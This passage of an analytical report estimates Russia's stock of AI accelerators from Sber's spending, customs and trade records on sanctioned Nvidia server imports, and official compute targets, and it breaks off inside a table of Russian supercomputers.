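| Share spent on AI servers (assumed) | 15% | 40% | 70% |
| Accelerators' share of server price | 55% | 65% | 80% |
| Price per accelerator in Russia | $60,000 | $45,500 | $33,000 |
| Accelerators bought | 2,500 | 10,400 | 30,800 |

In the middle case, Sber spends 60 billion of the 150 billion roubles (40%) on AI servers, and 39 billion of that (65%) goes to accelerators. At $45,500 (3.76 million roubles) each, that buys about 10,400 accelerators. The high estimate is 12 times the low one, mainly because the share spent on servers is unknown.

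The type of chip matters less here than for the 9,000 GPUs, because newer chips are both faster and more expensive. Servermall's two servers with eight B200s each cost €568,887 and €772,749, and each B200 has about 2.3 times the 16-bit performance of an H100. Across the four servers, the price per H100-equivalent ranges from €31,000 to €48,000. With the 30% markup, the 60 billion roubles in the middle case would buy between 10,400 and 15,900 H100-equivalents.

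Sber could have afforded the 9,000 GPUs. At the middle price they would have cost about 34 billion roubles, or 52 billion including the rest of the servers, spread over three years. The bank's AI budget for 2024 alone was twice that. This makes the expert's figure plausible but doesn't confirm it, since Sber could also have afforded half or twice as many chips.

For 2026, estimating chip purchases from spending looks much less reliable. Russia's server market grew by 30% to 180 billion roubles while the number of servers stayed the same, because memory and storage had become much more expensive, according to CNews' *Российский парадокс. Продажи серверов за год выросли на треть* (2026). Sber plans to spend 350 billion roubles, nearly twice CNews' figure for the whole market, so much of that money must be going on something other than servers sold in Russia.

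Supply may also have collapsed. Parallel imports of GPU servers fell from thousands in 2024 to tens in 2026, and delivery times rose from two months to six, according to figures from the Russian firm Kodik in CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026). On the middle assumptions, 350 billion roubles would buy about 24,000 chips, or 3,000 eight-chip servers. If Kodik's figures are even roughly right, Sber can't have bought anywhere near that many Nvidia chips through parallel imports. It may have spent the money on data centres and staff, found suppliers that Kodik doesn't know about, or spent less than it planned.

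### Sber's search for Chinese chips

Chinese accelerators are the obvious alternative. In May 2026, during Vladimir Putin's visit to China, Gref told Russian television that he hoped Sber could use Chinese chips for GigaChat (Reuters, *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia’s GigaChat AI model*, 2026). He didn't name a manufacturer. Tom's Hardware considered Huawei's Ascend 950 family the most likely candidate, and later references to Sber "wanting Ascend chips" may rest on this inference.

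Sber would be competing with much larger customers. Tom's Hardware reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has committed $5.6 billion to orders for one Huawei chip, the Ascend 950PR. Sber's entire AI budget for 2026 is about $4.2 billion. Alibaba and Tencent have also placed large orders. Huawei aims to make 750,000 of the 950PR in 2026, but its manufacturer, SMIC, has to discard many defective chips and takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into finished processors.

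Tom's Hardware reported no delivery to Sber and was unsure whether Huawei would set aside any chips for a buyer under sanctions. Production times alone make a large delivery in 2026 unlikely. If Huawei had started new wafers for Sber on the day Gref spoke, the chips would have been ready in January 2027. Any chips delivered earlier would have to come from stock or from production meant for other customers.

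China and Hong Kong supplied about 22% of Russia's imports of GPUs and other advanced parts in 2021 and 92% in a later year, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis in To Vima's *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*. The rise isn't evidence that Russia has switched to Chinese accelerators, because an Nvidia chip resold by a trader in Hong Kong counts towards the 92%.

Sber cannot turn to Russian manufacturers either. In January 2026 it paid 27 billion roubles for 41.9% of Element, the country's largest electronics producer, but Element makes chips mainly for defence and industry. Russia's most advanced chipmaking plan is to reach 65-nanometre technology by 2030, which Tom's Hardware puts about 25 years behind the leading manufacturers.

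Even a minor Huawei customer could receive a lot of chips by Russian standards. One per cent of the 950PRs planned for 2026 would be 7,500, close to the 9,000 GPUs that Sber reportedly took three years to collect. Huawei designed the 950PR mainly for running models, especially for processing users' prompts. Its counterpart for training, the 950DT, was not due until the last quarter of 2026. Sber might therefore benefit only indirectly at first, by moving some of GigaChat's traffic to 950PRs and freeing Nvidia chips for training.

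## What customs and trade records show

Importers have to declare what a shipment contains, so customs records can include details that company statements leave out. In the best-documented case, an Indian company sent Russia 1,111 servers in 2024 that probably held about 8,900 AI accelerators. National totals for categories of goods are much less informative, and the Russian customs service seems to have removed the most relevant categories from its database for 2025.

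### From a shipment to a statistic

When goods cross a border, the trader or an agent files a declaration that describes the goods and gives their tariff code, quantity, weight, value and country of origin, and the names of the sender and receiver. Customs officers open only a small share of shipments, so most records show only what the trader declared. Comparing the entries in a declaration can still reveal some false ones. A server with eight accelerators weighs about 100 kilograms and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a declaration that gives 5 kilograms or $2,000 for one must be wrong.

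Analysts get these declarations in two forms. Statistical offices add them up by tariff code and partner country, drop the names, and pass the totals to the United Nations. Trade-data companies sell individual declarations, including Russian ones, with the names and product descriptions. The UN totals cover most countries over many years, but only an individual declaration can show which server model someone imported.

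The first six digits of a tariff code mean the same thing in nearly every country, and no six-digit code is specific to AI accelerators. An accelerator can arrive under at least three codes, depending on what it comes in:

- 8542.31 is for bare chips. BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024), a US government list of goods that Russia seeks for its weapons, describes the code as "processors and controllers". It covers a GPU worth thousands of dollars and a washing machine's controller worth less than one.
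- 8471.50 is for processing units, including complete servers. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026) applies it to Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs, and also to each of the rack's 18 trays. The same agency's *The tariff classification of a motherboard from China* (2026) applies it to a small motherboard for gaming and AI computers. One "unit" can therefore mean 72 accelerators, four or none.
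- 8473.30 is for computer parts, which include many plug-in cards. American customs officers used it for an AI accelerator in *The tariff classification of the Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit from China* (2022) and for a graphics unit in *The tariff classification of an External Graphics Processing Unit from Taiwan* (2025). A case before the U.S. Court of International Trade (2026) concerned Nvidia boards for mining cryptocurrency, which also came in under this code.

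Countries add their own digits to the international tariff codes, but these help only a little. The United States has a ten-digit export code for GPUs, shown in Base's *Schedule B 8542.31.00.40*, but it doesn't separate AI chips from gaming chips. Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, had to use a language model to classify the American ten-digit codes and find the goods that go into AI infrastructure. Shipping documents are also hard to search, because invoices and bills of lading often lack a tariff code and sellers describe the same goods in many different ways (McKinney 2023).

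### Russia through its partners' figures

Russia's customs service stopped publishing import and export data in 2022, saying it wanted to prevent errors and "speculation", Reuters reported. It resumed monthly publication in March 2023, according to The Moscow Times (2023), but in categories too broad to count accelerators.

Economists turned to mirror statistics, which are trade figures taken from a country's partners because its own are withheld or doubted. China's recorded exports to Russia, for example, should equal Russia's imports from China. *Russian export earnings start to decline, recovery in imports continues* (2022), from the Bank of Finland's BOFIT, is an early example of this method.

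The method works only for partners that publish good figures. Bruegel's *Russian foreign trade tracker* (2022), which the Brussels think tank still updates, collects data from 38 countries that accounted for 80% of Russia's trade in 2019, but not from Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates. Restricted chips tend to travel through intermediaries, so such a dataset probably misses a larger share of them than of ordinary goods.

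### The 84% fall

The best-known estimate for AI chips is a Wall Street Journal analysis of UN trade data, republished by To Vima. The analysis found that Russia's imports of GPUs and other chips essential for AI had fallen 84% from their prewar level. It also found that China and Hong Kong's share had risen from 22% in 2021 to 92%.

The article appeared in December 2025 and gives the later figures for "last year", which was 2024. The Journal doesn't name the pre-war year behind the 84%, but 2021 is the likeliest, as the last full year before the invasion. If both percentages cover the same goods, they can be combined by setting total imports in 2021 to 100:

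| Source of imports | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China and Hong Kong | 22 | 14.7 | −33% |
| Everywhere else | 78 | 1.3 | −98% |
| Total | 100 | 16 | −84% |

On this reading, Russia bought less from China and Hong Kong in 2024 than before the war. Their share rose because imports from everywhere else had almost disappeared.

The 84% fall is a weak guide to the number of accelerators. The Journal doesn't name the tariff codes it used, and any code for chips would cover mostly ordinary processors. Some of the fall could also come from a change in data source. Russia published detailed figures for 2021 but not for 2024, so the Journal may have compared Russia's own figures for 2021 with its trading partners' figures for 2024.

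### 1,111 Dell servers

Individual records give a very different picture of the same year. In a Bloomberg investigation, *How Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips*, Lin, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) analysed data from the trade-tracking firms ImportGenius and NBD and found that Shreya Life Sciences, an Indian pharmaceutical company, had exported 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers to Russia between April and August 2024. Two Russian trading companies imported the servers, which were worth $300 million.

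Each XE9680 holds eight accelerators, so the 1,111 servers would hold 8,888. Specifications for 998 of the servers listed Nvidia's H100, for a total of 7,984 H100s. The other 113 could contain different Nvidia or AMD chips. If they also had H100s, the batch would equal about 8,900 H100-equivalents, more than five times the combined capacity of the seven Russian machines on the 2021 TOP500. That total is close to the 9,000 GPUs that Sber had reportedly accumulated, but the match may be a coincidence because the records list traders rather than final users.

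The declared price supports the count of eight H100s per server. Dividing $300 million by 1,111 servers gives $270,000 each, and TechSpot reports an average of $260,000. The cheaper of the two eight-H100 servers in Servermall's catalogue costs about $307,000. If each chip costs $30,000, the same server would cost about $187,000 with four chips and $67,000 with none. The declared price fits eight H100s much better than four or none, especially for a bulk order. It doesn't include any markup the Russian traders added when they resold the servers.

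The numbers also fit India's imports. Indian records show 1,407 servers of the same Dell model arriving from Malaysia between March and August 2024, and shipping documents list Malaysia as the country of origin for at least 834 of the servers bound for Russia. Shreya also had little reason to disguise the goods, since India hasn't joined the sanctions and the exports were legal there, according to Lin and colleagues.

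Shreya's servers probably make up most of what this channel supplied. One of the Russian importers also bought from a second Indian company, Hayers Infotech. The two exporters together sent Russia an estimated $434 million of advanced goods from February 2022, according to The Asia Business Daily's *India Was a Hole*. Subtracting Shreya's Dell servers leaves $134 million. If the exporters sold nothing but servers, that would pay for about 500 more at the same price, or 4,000 accelerators.

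### How both findings can be true

The Journal's total almost certainly left out the $300 million of Dell servers from India. The Journal counts India under "everywhere else", a category that made up 8% of the 2024 total. If that 8% included the servers, the total would have to be at least $3.75 billion for 2024 and at least $23 billion for 2021. Russia can't plausibly have spent that much on AI chips alone in 2021, since The Insider's *Covering their trail* (2025) puts all of its 2024 imports of sanctioned goods for machine building, electronics and metallurgy at $22 billion.

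The simplest explanation is that the Journal counted chips and parts, while the accelerators entered Russia inside complete servers, which customs records under a different code. Recorded chip imports were very small by 2024. The Insider's *Sovereign cyberpunk*, an investigation of Russia's server industry, found $13 million of processors from Intel, AMD and Altera in that year's customs data, while Shreya's servers were worth 23 times as much.

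Russia's recorded chip trade could shrink by 84% even in a year when it imported thousands of H100s, so it would be a mistake to estimate its 2024 accelerator purchases at 16% of the pre-war number.

### What happened after 2024

A count like Bloomberg's is much harder to make for 2025. The Insider found that about 180 categories of high-tech goods, including computer units and integrated circuits, had vanished from Russian customs data at the same time. Companies that had imported only chips also disappeared from the customs records, although tax data showed no sign that they had closed or shrunk. The zeros for servers in 2025 are evidence of concealment and can't be used to estimate how many servers arrived.

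The Bell reports that Heli Simola, an economist at the Bank of Finland, tested 31 Russian data series, on subjects such as wages and company profits, and found no evidence of widespread manipulation. One of her tests checked whether first digits occur in the proportions that real data usually show. This can expose invented numbers, but it wouldn't detect the deletion of whole categories of imports.

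The main evidence for 2026 is Kodik's estimate, reported by CNews that November, that parallel imports of GPU servers fell from thousands in 2024 to tens in 2026. The 2024 figure agrees with Bloomberg's. One exporter, Shreya, shipped 1,111 servers in five months, a rate of about 2,700 a year.

Kodik's figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates, but even going from 2,000 servers to 90 would be a drop of more than 95%. At eight accelerators each, 20 to 90 servers would bring in only 160 to 720 accelerators. The table lists this range with the other recent counts.

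| What was counted | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs and other AI chips, by value | pre-war to 2024 | −84% |
| Intel and AMD processors in customs data, by number | 2023 to 2024 | −93% |
| All parallel imports, by value | January–November, 2024 to 2025 | −45% |
| GPU servers by parallel import, by number | 2024 to 2026 | more than −95% |

Part of the fall in GPU server imports may reflect a general decline in parallel imports. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s Parallel Imports of Western Goods Fall Nearly 50% in 2025* (2026) attributes this decline to tighter government controls and disruption at the borders. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Illusion of Stability* (2026) puts all parallel imports at $20.9 billion in the first eleven months of 2025, down from $37.9 billion a year earlier. GPU server imports fell much further, so factors specific to them must also have contributed.

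From 27 May 2026, Russia's Ministry of Industry and Trade no longer allowed parallel import of computers and storage devices from about 20 brands. The brands, listed in www1.ru's *Russian Ministry of Industry and Trade narrows import* (2026), include HPE, Inspur and xFusion, which make GPU servers, but not Dell or Supermicro. Data centres suffered most from the order, and by October the government was working on changes to it, according to ServerNews' *Власти России собираются упростить импорт IT-оборудования для ЦОД* (2026).

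Supply seems to have tightened before the order took effect. The supplier Gigant told CNews that the average cost of renting dedicated GPU equipment for AI was 2.3 million roubles a month in the first five months of 2026, 64% more than a year earlier. Growing demand could have caused some of this increase, and Gigant benefits if customers think they should buy soon. Still, the increase makes it less likely that large numbers of GPU servers were entering Russia by some other route.

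Kodik's figures leave out accelerators that arrive without a server. The Russian manufacturer Yadro has announced a server that takes up to four Nvidia H200s (www1.ru, 2026). Its cards have to be imported, but they wouldn't appear in a count of imported GPU servers. The figures also leave out Chinese accelerators sold to Russia with the maker's consent, because those aren't parallel imports. Kodik's figures are therefore good evidence that the trade in complete Western servers collapsed, but weaker evidence about accelerators as a whole.

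### Errors that make the count too low

Misdeclared goods are probably the largest source of undercounting. Customs records can be checked against purchases of ordinary processors, which Russian server makers discuss more openly than purchases of AI chips. The customs service recorded about 37,000 Intel and AMD processors entering Russia in 2024, down from 537,000 in 2023. Notebookcheck's *Intel and AMD CPU imports into Russia plunge on paper* reports that one manufacturer, Rikor, bought more than 120,000 processors in 2024, over three times the recorded national total.

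An executive quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Intel and AMD imports in Russia fell by up to 95%* attributed the recorded drop to delivery papers that don't include the word "processor". Rikor could have bought some of its processors from stock that distributors had imported in 2023. But other manufacturers also reported buying several times more than the year before, and leftover stock is unlikely to explain all of that.

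Nobody has published a similar test for accelerators. A factor of three can't be assumed to apply to them, because a trader can hide a box of processors among other parts more easily than a 100-kilogram accelerator server. Loose accelerator cards are more like processors in this respect.

Some foreign servers also enter Russia passed off as domestic products, according to www1.ru's *Russian Server Market Drops by 15%* (2025). Russian state bodies and companies have to favour domestic equipment, so sellers gain from the relabelling even when no sanctions apply. An analyst who searches the records for Dell or Supermicro would miss these servers.

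### Errors that make the count too high

Re-exports are easy to count twice. The 1,407 Dell servers that India imported and the 1,111 that Shreya exported are largely the same machines. Adding them gives 2,518 servers and more than 20,000 accelerators, when the true number of servers can't be much above 1,407. To avoid this, an analyst has to count only shipments into Russia. Even then, one record may list a server under India, which sent it, while another lists the same server under Malaysia, where it was made.

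The Insider cites a figure of 35,000 servers delivered to Russia in 2024, of which Shreya's shipments made up about 3%. Most servers have no accelerators, so multiplying the total by eight would overstate the number of accelerators. It would give 280,000, over 30 times the number in Shreya's shipments.

Gaming cards inflate any total for graphics processors or computer parts. Even among GPU servers, Gigant says that AI and machine learning account for only 33% of orders, and that much of the other demand is for rendering, software development and data processing. Many of these servers may contain workstation or gaming cards, so assuming that each of Kodik's "thousands" of servers held eight H100s would probably overstate Russia's AI imports in 2024.

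Resale makes it hard to combine import records with other sources. The companies that imported the Dell servers are traders, and The Insider considers it virtually impossible to trace each part from customs to the final customer. If a Russian cloud company later announces that it has bought 500 H100s, those chips may already be in the import count. A trader could also sell some of the servers outside Russia, and they would then not belong in Russia's installed stock.

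Military demand affects import totals for chips far more than totals for servers. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes how ordinary commercial chips end up in Russian cruise missiles. Ukrainian investigators have identified 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons. These are mostly cheap parts such as microcontrollers, which can share customs code 8542.31 with GPUs but can't train a model. The military may also have obtained some accelerators, which would count towards Russia's installed stock, but commercial developers would be unlikely to get to use them.

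## Capacity that the government declares and plans

Officials describe Russia's computing power mostly through goals, rankings and forecasts, without listing the machines behind them. Their figures fall into four groups:

- A **baseline** is the capacity that existed on a stated date.
- A **target** is a level that the government has undertaken to reach.
- A **forecast** is what officials expect somebody to build or need.
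- A **proposal** is a suggestion that nobody has agreed to pay for.

Only a baseline describes chips that exist, and baselines are the rarest of the four.

### The national AI strategy

Vladimir Putin approved Russia's national AI strategy in October 2019. The English translation in CSET's *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019) contains no numerical target for compute; the strategy left the numbers to a later action plan. By 2024, Russia was to have high-performance data centres for its AI developers, and microprocessors as fast and energy-efficient as foreign ones. By 2030, it was to open specialised data centres that run on Russian microprocessors.

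Almost any new building could meet the goal for data centres. The goal for microprocessors was easier to test, and Russia clearly missed it, since its most advanced chipmaking plan is still only to reach 65-nanometre technology by 2030.

Putin signed a revised strategy in February 2024, with around 40 pages of amendments, according to TASS. HSE University's *Искусственный интеллект в России* (2025) notes that the strategy's key tasks now included more compute for AI. The same study used text-mining software to rank the priorities of Russian AI policy. Computing resources came eighth out of ten, with a weight of 0.07 on a scale where the top priority scores 1, compared with 0.23 for the United States.

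Putin has publicly called for the capacity of Russian supercomputers to rise at least tenfold. He made the call to the government and leading companies before signing the revision (Interfax's *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly*). In his address to parliament in late February 2024, he set 2030 as the target date, according to Shilov's *Russian government to issue grants enabling companies and researchers to rent supercomputers*.

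A Kremlin order from the same winter, quoted by the business news site bne IntelliNews, required the government to set specific parameters for supercomputers "located in the Russian Federation". That wording covers both company and state machines, but it leaves unclear whether a bank's cloud servers count as a supercomputer. It also doesn't specify a number format.

### Ten times what?

The most obvious baseline for a tenfold increase is the seven Russian machines on the TOP500 in November 2021. Their Linpack scores total about 74 petaflop/s, so ten times that would be 0.74 exaflop/s. Their combined 16-bit peak was about 1.63 exaflop/s, and ten times that would be 16.3 exaflop/s. The table converts each total into H100s, using the chip's highest 64-bit peak of 67 teraflop/s and its 16-bit peak of 989 teraflop/s.

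| Reading of the target | Total in 2030, exaflop/s | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the 64-bit Linpack total | 0.74 | at least 11,000 |
| Ten times the 16-bit peak | 16.3 | 16,500 |
| The Linpack target, misread as 16-bit | 0.74 | 745 |

The last reading would make the target meaningless, because the seven machines already had more than twice that capacity in 2021. Under the other two readings, the target is demanding but not absurd. If the 1,111 Dell servers from India all held H100s, they would cover about half of the 16,500, provided the government counted them. They would contribute nothing if it counted only machines that their owners had publicly declared as supercomputers.

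Five machines worldwide each reach at least 1 exaflop/s on Linpack, according to slides from SINP MSU (2026), a nuclear physics institute at Moscow State University. The fastest, China's LineShine, scores 2.2 exaflop/s, about three times what all of Russia's machines together would score after a tenfold increase from 2021.

### The proposal for ten supercomputers

In late 2023 Digital Economy, an organisation with close ties to the government, said that Russia could build ten supercomputers by 2030 with 10,000–15,000 GPUs, taking the H100 as its reference chip. Press reports differ on whether this number applies to each machine or to all ten. Shilov's *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs to Build Top 10* applies it to each, while bne IntelliNews at one point gives a total of 15,000.

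The cost estimate shows that 10,000–15,000 H100s is the count for each machine, not for all ten together. Maxim Koposov, head of the Russian technology firm Promobit, put the price of the ten machines at $6 billion. If each had 10,000–15,000 H100s, the total would be 100,000–150,000 chips at $40,000–60,000 each, including servers. That is close to the price in Servermall's catalogue, where an eight-H100 server costs $38,000–54,000 per chip. If all ten machines shared 15,000 chips, each chip would cost $400,000.

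The proposal was for 60 to 90 times the capacity of Russia's seven TOP500 machines, and the government's AI budget was far too small to pay for it. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin announced 5.2 billion roubles of federal support for AI in 2024 (Interfax's *Russia to spend over 5 bln rubles to support development of AI*), or about $58 million at the time. The government's main AI programme, the federal project "Artificial Intelligence", had a total of 24.1 billion roubles from the budget and 5.1 billion from other sources, according to *National strategy*, which appears to be a page from the government's AI portal. The project's entire funding would have paid for only about a twentieth of the ten proposed machines, and it also had to cover research centres, training and pilot schemes.

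None of the ten proposed machines seems to exist. The Indian shipments and Sber's reported 9,000 GPUs are the largest batches of chips for which there is any evidence, and neither would fill one machine of the smallest proposed size. Koposov himself doubted that anyone could bring in so many chips without the manufacturer noticing, and thought the money would be better spent on developing Russian GPUs.

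### A factor of a thousand

Shilov's article also contains a unit error. It gives the performance of one of the proposed machines as "some 450 FP64 TFLOPS" (450 teraflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic) and equates this with half an exaflop, which is more than a thousand times as much. The unit should be petaflop/s. Even Yandex's Chervonenkis, with about a tenth as many chips of an older type, scored 21,530 teraflop/s on Linpack.

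With the unit corrected, the figure is reasonable for 64-bit arithmetic, though other sources would give different figures. RSC, a Russian supercomputer builder, rates a server with eight H100s at 208 teraflop/s, or 26 teraflop/s per chip, in Moskovsky's *Hardware and software solutions by RSC* (2025). Nvidia's highest 64-bit figure is for the chip's matrix circuits. The table applies each rate to a machine with 15,000 H100s.

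| Rate used | Teraflop/s per chip | Whole machine, exaflop/s |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, RSC's rating | 26 | 0.39 |
| 64-bit, Shilov's figure after correction | 30 | 0.45 |
| 64-bit, matrix circuits | 67 | 1.0 |
| 16-bit | 989 | 14.8 |

If the printed 450 teraflop/s were a 16-bit figure, the machine would have less than half the capacity of a single H100.

Chervonenkis has 1,592 A100s, but Shilov and bne IntelliNews both also mistakenly give this as its number of nodes. Each node is a server with eight A100s, so anyone who multiplied their figure by eight would credit Yandex with 12,736 A100s.

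### Claims to a top-ten place

In February 2024 Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko told a technology forum that Russia was in the world's top ten for total supercomputer power, according to www1.ru's *Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko* (2024). He did not name the ranking he used, but the most likely basis is the TOP500, whose editors also add up the scores by country. Russia ranked eighth on that measure in November 2021.

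The claim would then rest on the 64-bit scores of the same seven machines, and company machines accounted for 97% of the total. The claim was also out of date, or nearly so, because Russia's total had not risen for more than two years while other countries added machines. Russia ranked only 12th by number of machines in June 2023, and HSE University's study gives the same rank.

That study also ranks Russia ninth in the world by number of data centres, with 297 in 2023. This count is an even worse guide to AI compute, because a data centre could have 10,000 accelerators or none. China had 449 data centres, only about 1.5 times as many as Russia, although its AI capacity is hundreds of times larger.

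### Plans from 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 Putin told the government to consider creating a national supercomputing centre (insideHPC's *Putin Pushes for Russian National Supercomputing Center*, 2025) and to report back by 15 July (www1.ru's *National Supercomputer Center May Appear in Russia*, 2025). He ordered only a study, so it counts as a proposal. In 2026 he ordered a national AI plan and a way to fund the industry that would draw on the state, private business, state corporations and the defence sector, according to Business Magazine's *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development*. Neither order came with a published budget for chips.

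The grants that Shilov described help companies and researchers rent time on supercomputers. They change who can use existing chips but don't increase the number of chips unless the supercomputers' owners respond by buying more. The government also planned to refund the cost of connecting new AI supercomputers to the power grid, which encourages construction but doesn't help builders get around the export bans.

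In March 2025 Dariy Khalitov, a vice-president of the state-controlled telecoms company Rostelecom, said Russia would need 70,000 GPUs for AI by 2030, according to www1.ru's *AI Market in Russia Lacks Video Cards* (2025). A director at MTS's cloud business agreed. According to the article, Russian data centres already had about 10,000.

The figure of 10,000 looks low as a national baseline, because the TOP500 machines of 2021 and the Indian shipments of 2024 together come to more than 14,000 accelerators. The 10,000 may cover only commercial data centres that rent out their chips, or leave out purchases that the owners did not disclose. Rostelecom sells data-centre services, so it also had a reason to emphasise the shortage.

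Officials mostly measure data centres by electrical power. Deputy Energy Minister Petr Konyushenko said in January 2026 that AI data centres would require 2–2.5 gigawatts by 2030, and that demand would then grow by about 20% a year (www1.ru (2026)). In June, TASS reported that Deputy Prime Minister Alexander Novak had forecast that the capacity of all Russian data centres would rise from 1.8 to 4.3 gigawatts by 2030. If both forecasts are right, AI would account for most of the growth.

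These gigawatts are hard to reconcile with 70,000 GPUs. An H100 draws 700 watts, and doubling that to allow for the rest of the server and for cooling gives 1.4 kilowatts per chip:

- 70,000 H100s × 1.4 kW ≈ 98 megawatts
- 2,000–2,500 megawatts ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 1.4–1.8 million H100s

The power in the energy ministry's forecast would therefore run at least 20 times as many chips as the industry said it needed. The forecast relies on the prospects that companies described to a government working group, and a company that wants a grid connection has good reason to ask for more power than it will use. The "AI data centres" in the forecast may also contain many ordinary servers. Novak's total looks optimistic too, because he put the growth in data centres' power consumption at about 18% a year, and at that rate 1.8 gigawatts would grow to only about 3.8 by the end of 2030.

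### Beside China's official figures

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology publishes a national total for "intelligent computing", its term for AI capacity. The total was 2,185 exaflop/s at the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year, according to *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI*. The ministry's new five-year plan targets 9,800 exaflop/s by 2030 and calls for clusters of 100,000 or more accelerators.

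The article doesn't give the number format, but the total can't plausibly be 64-bit. Reaching 2,185 exaflop/s at 64 bits would take about 33 million H100s, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate of over 15 million H100-equivalents for the whole world. At 16 bits it would take 2.2 million, which is believable. In the table, the Chinese figures are assumed to be 16-bit, and two Russian figures are converted to match. The ranges depend on whether the GPUs are A100s or H100s.

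| | Latest baseline, exaflop/s | 2030, exaflop/s |
|---|---|---|
| China, official figures | 2,185 | 9,800 |
| Russia, seven TOP500 machines of 2021 and ten times their capacity | 1.63 | 16.3 |
| Russia, industry's 10,000 GPUs and stated need for 70,000 | 3.1–9.9 | 22–69 |

The GPU figures are fairer to compare with the Chinese total, because that total covers computing infrastructure in general and not only ranked machines. By these figures, China has between 220 and 700 times Russia's capacity. If both countries met their 2030 figures, the ratio would fall to between 140 and 450. Comparing the Chinese goal with Russia's 64-bit Linpack target of 0.74 exaflop/s would give a ratio of about 13,000, mostly because the two use different number formats.

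China's rate of growth is even harder for Russia to match. By the ministry's figures, China added an average of 3.8 exaflop/s a day in the year to June 2026, more than twice the combined 16-bit capacity of all seven Russian machines.

### Using plans in an estimate

An estimate of the installed stock should leave out planned machines until there is separate evidence of the chips. Past plans give little reason to count them sooner. The microprocessors planned in the 2019 strategy didn't arrive on time, and the ten supercomputers never got past the proposal stage.

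Plans are more helpful for judging what officials and companies considered possible. Even the ten-supercomputer proposal, by far the most ambitious plan that specifies a number of chips, would have given Russia at most 150,000 H100s in 2030, equal to about 1% of the world's AI compute in 2026. Researchers can also use forecasts of electricity demand to decide where to look next. According to Novak, Moscow and the surrounding region have about 80% of Russia's operating data centres. A new site that draws hundreds of megawatts needs substations and power lines, which are much harder to hide than a shipment of chips.

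## Adding the sources up to a national stock

Russia had AI accelerators equivalent to roughly 16,000 H100s in late 2026, with a plausible range of 10,000 to 39,000. This is an original calculation from the machines, purchases and imports described so far, and no official total exists to check it against. The result depends on which chips count as Russian and on not counting the same chip twice.

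### Which chips count

"Russian compute" could mean chips in Russia, chips that Russian companies own, or chips that Russian developers use. Pilz and colleagues point out that a supercomputer's owner may have its headquarters in another country, and that many machines are open to remote customers. The choice of definition can make a large difference to where a country stands. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links companies with headquarters in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but finds only one on Swiss territory. Vietnam has one position through its companies and four on its territory.

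The installed stock counts chips located in Russia, including those still in a warehouse. Chips in Russia run on Russian electricity and fall under Russian law, and those that arrived after 2022 had to get around the export bans. None of this applies to Russian-owned chips in other countries, so the stock excludes them.

The hardest case for an ownership rule is ISEG, a Nebius machine with 1,520 H100s. It stands in Finland, and until the 2024 split it belonged to the same group as Yandex's Russian business. The group's parent company was Dutch, so it isn't clear that the machine was ever Russian-owned. If it was, Russia lost almost as much capacity in the split as its seven TOP500 machines have together, although no hardware moved. Under the location rule, ISEG never counted. Calling it Russian would make even less sense now, because Nebius sells computing power to Microsoft under a multi-billion-dollar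 agreement that, according to *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (Kiselev, 2026), no company based in Russia could have won.

The national stock excludes foreign cloud capacity for the same reason. A Russian developer who rents 1,000 H100s in Kazakhstan can train a larger model, but the chips are part of Kazakhstan's stock. Chips in a Moscow data centre count even if a foreign customer rents them.

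The estimate leaves out gaming and workstation cards, although a broader definition of an AI chip could include them. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that Selectel rents out, has circuits for multiplying matrices and supports short number formats, but it lacks the fast memory and chip-to-chip links of a data-centre accelerator. It has about a sixth of an H100's 16-bit performance, so 10,000 of these cards would on paper add about 1,700 H100-equivalents, as much as all seven TOP500 machines, though they would be far worse at training a large model. Leaving the cards out also makes the comparison with the world total in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* fairer, because that total covers only dedicated AI accelerators.

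The stock includes accelerators in military data centres but not chips inside weapons. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Chinese Export of Restricted High Priority Battlefield Items to Russia* describes how Nvidia's Jetson modules, small computers for robots and vehicles, help the Lancet attack drone identify and track targets. One older model, the Jetson TX2, peaks at about 1.3 trillion FLOP/s, so 10,000 of them would match the peak speed of only 13 H100s. There is no public count of the armed forces' data-centre accelerators. Any that came through commercial traders are already in the import figures, so the estimate doesn't add them separately.

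### How researchers build national counts

Pilz and colleagues used the most thorough public method to build their dataset of AI supercomputers. They ran Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "A100 cluster", one 12-day window at a time from January 2019 to early 2025, and searched year by year for each country's name. A language model then extracted machine names and chip counts from more than 20,000 web pages, producing about 2,500 candidates that the researchers checked by hand. They also took entries from the TOP500, technical papers on AI models and GPU rental marketplaces. Two analysts searched in Chinese, but the paper's description of its methods mentions no similar search in Russian. A Russian machine would probably enter the dataset only through the TOP500 or English-language news.

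To qualify, a machine must also have, on the day it starts work, at least 1% of the performance of the world's largest known AI supercomputer. In 2021 the largest was China's Sunway OceanLight, at about 6,000 H100-equivalents, so the threshold was about 60. For systems that start after 2024, Epoch AI fixed the threshold at 1,000 H100-equivalents.

| Russian machine | Start | H100-equivalents | Minimum at the time | Qualifies? |
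|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christofari | 2019 | 139–152 | 35 | yes |
| Chervonenkis, Galushkin, Lyapunov, Christofari Neo | 2021 | 250–502 each | 60 | yes |
| Grom | 2021 | 46–57 | 60 | just too small |
| MSU-270 | 2023 | 100–404, probably 200 | 146 | probably |
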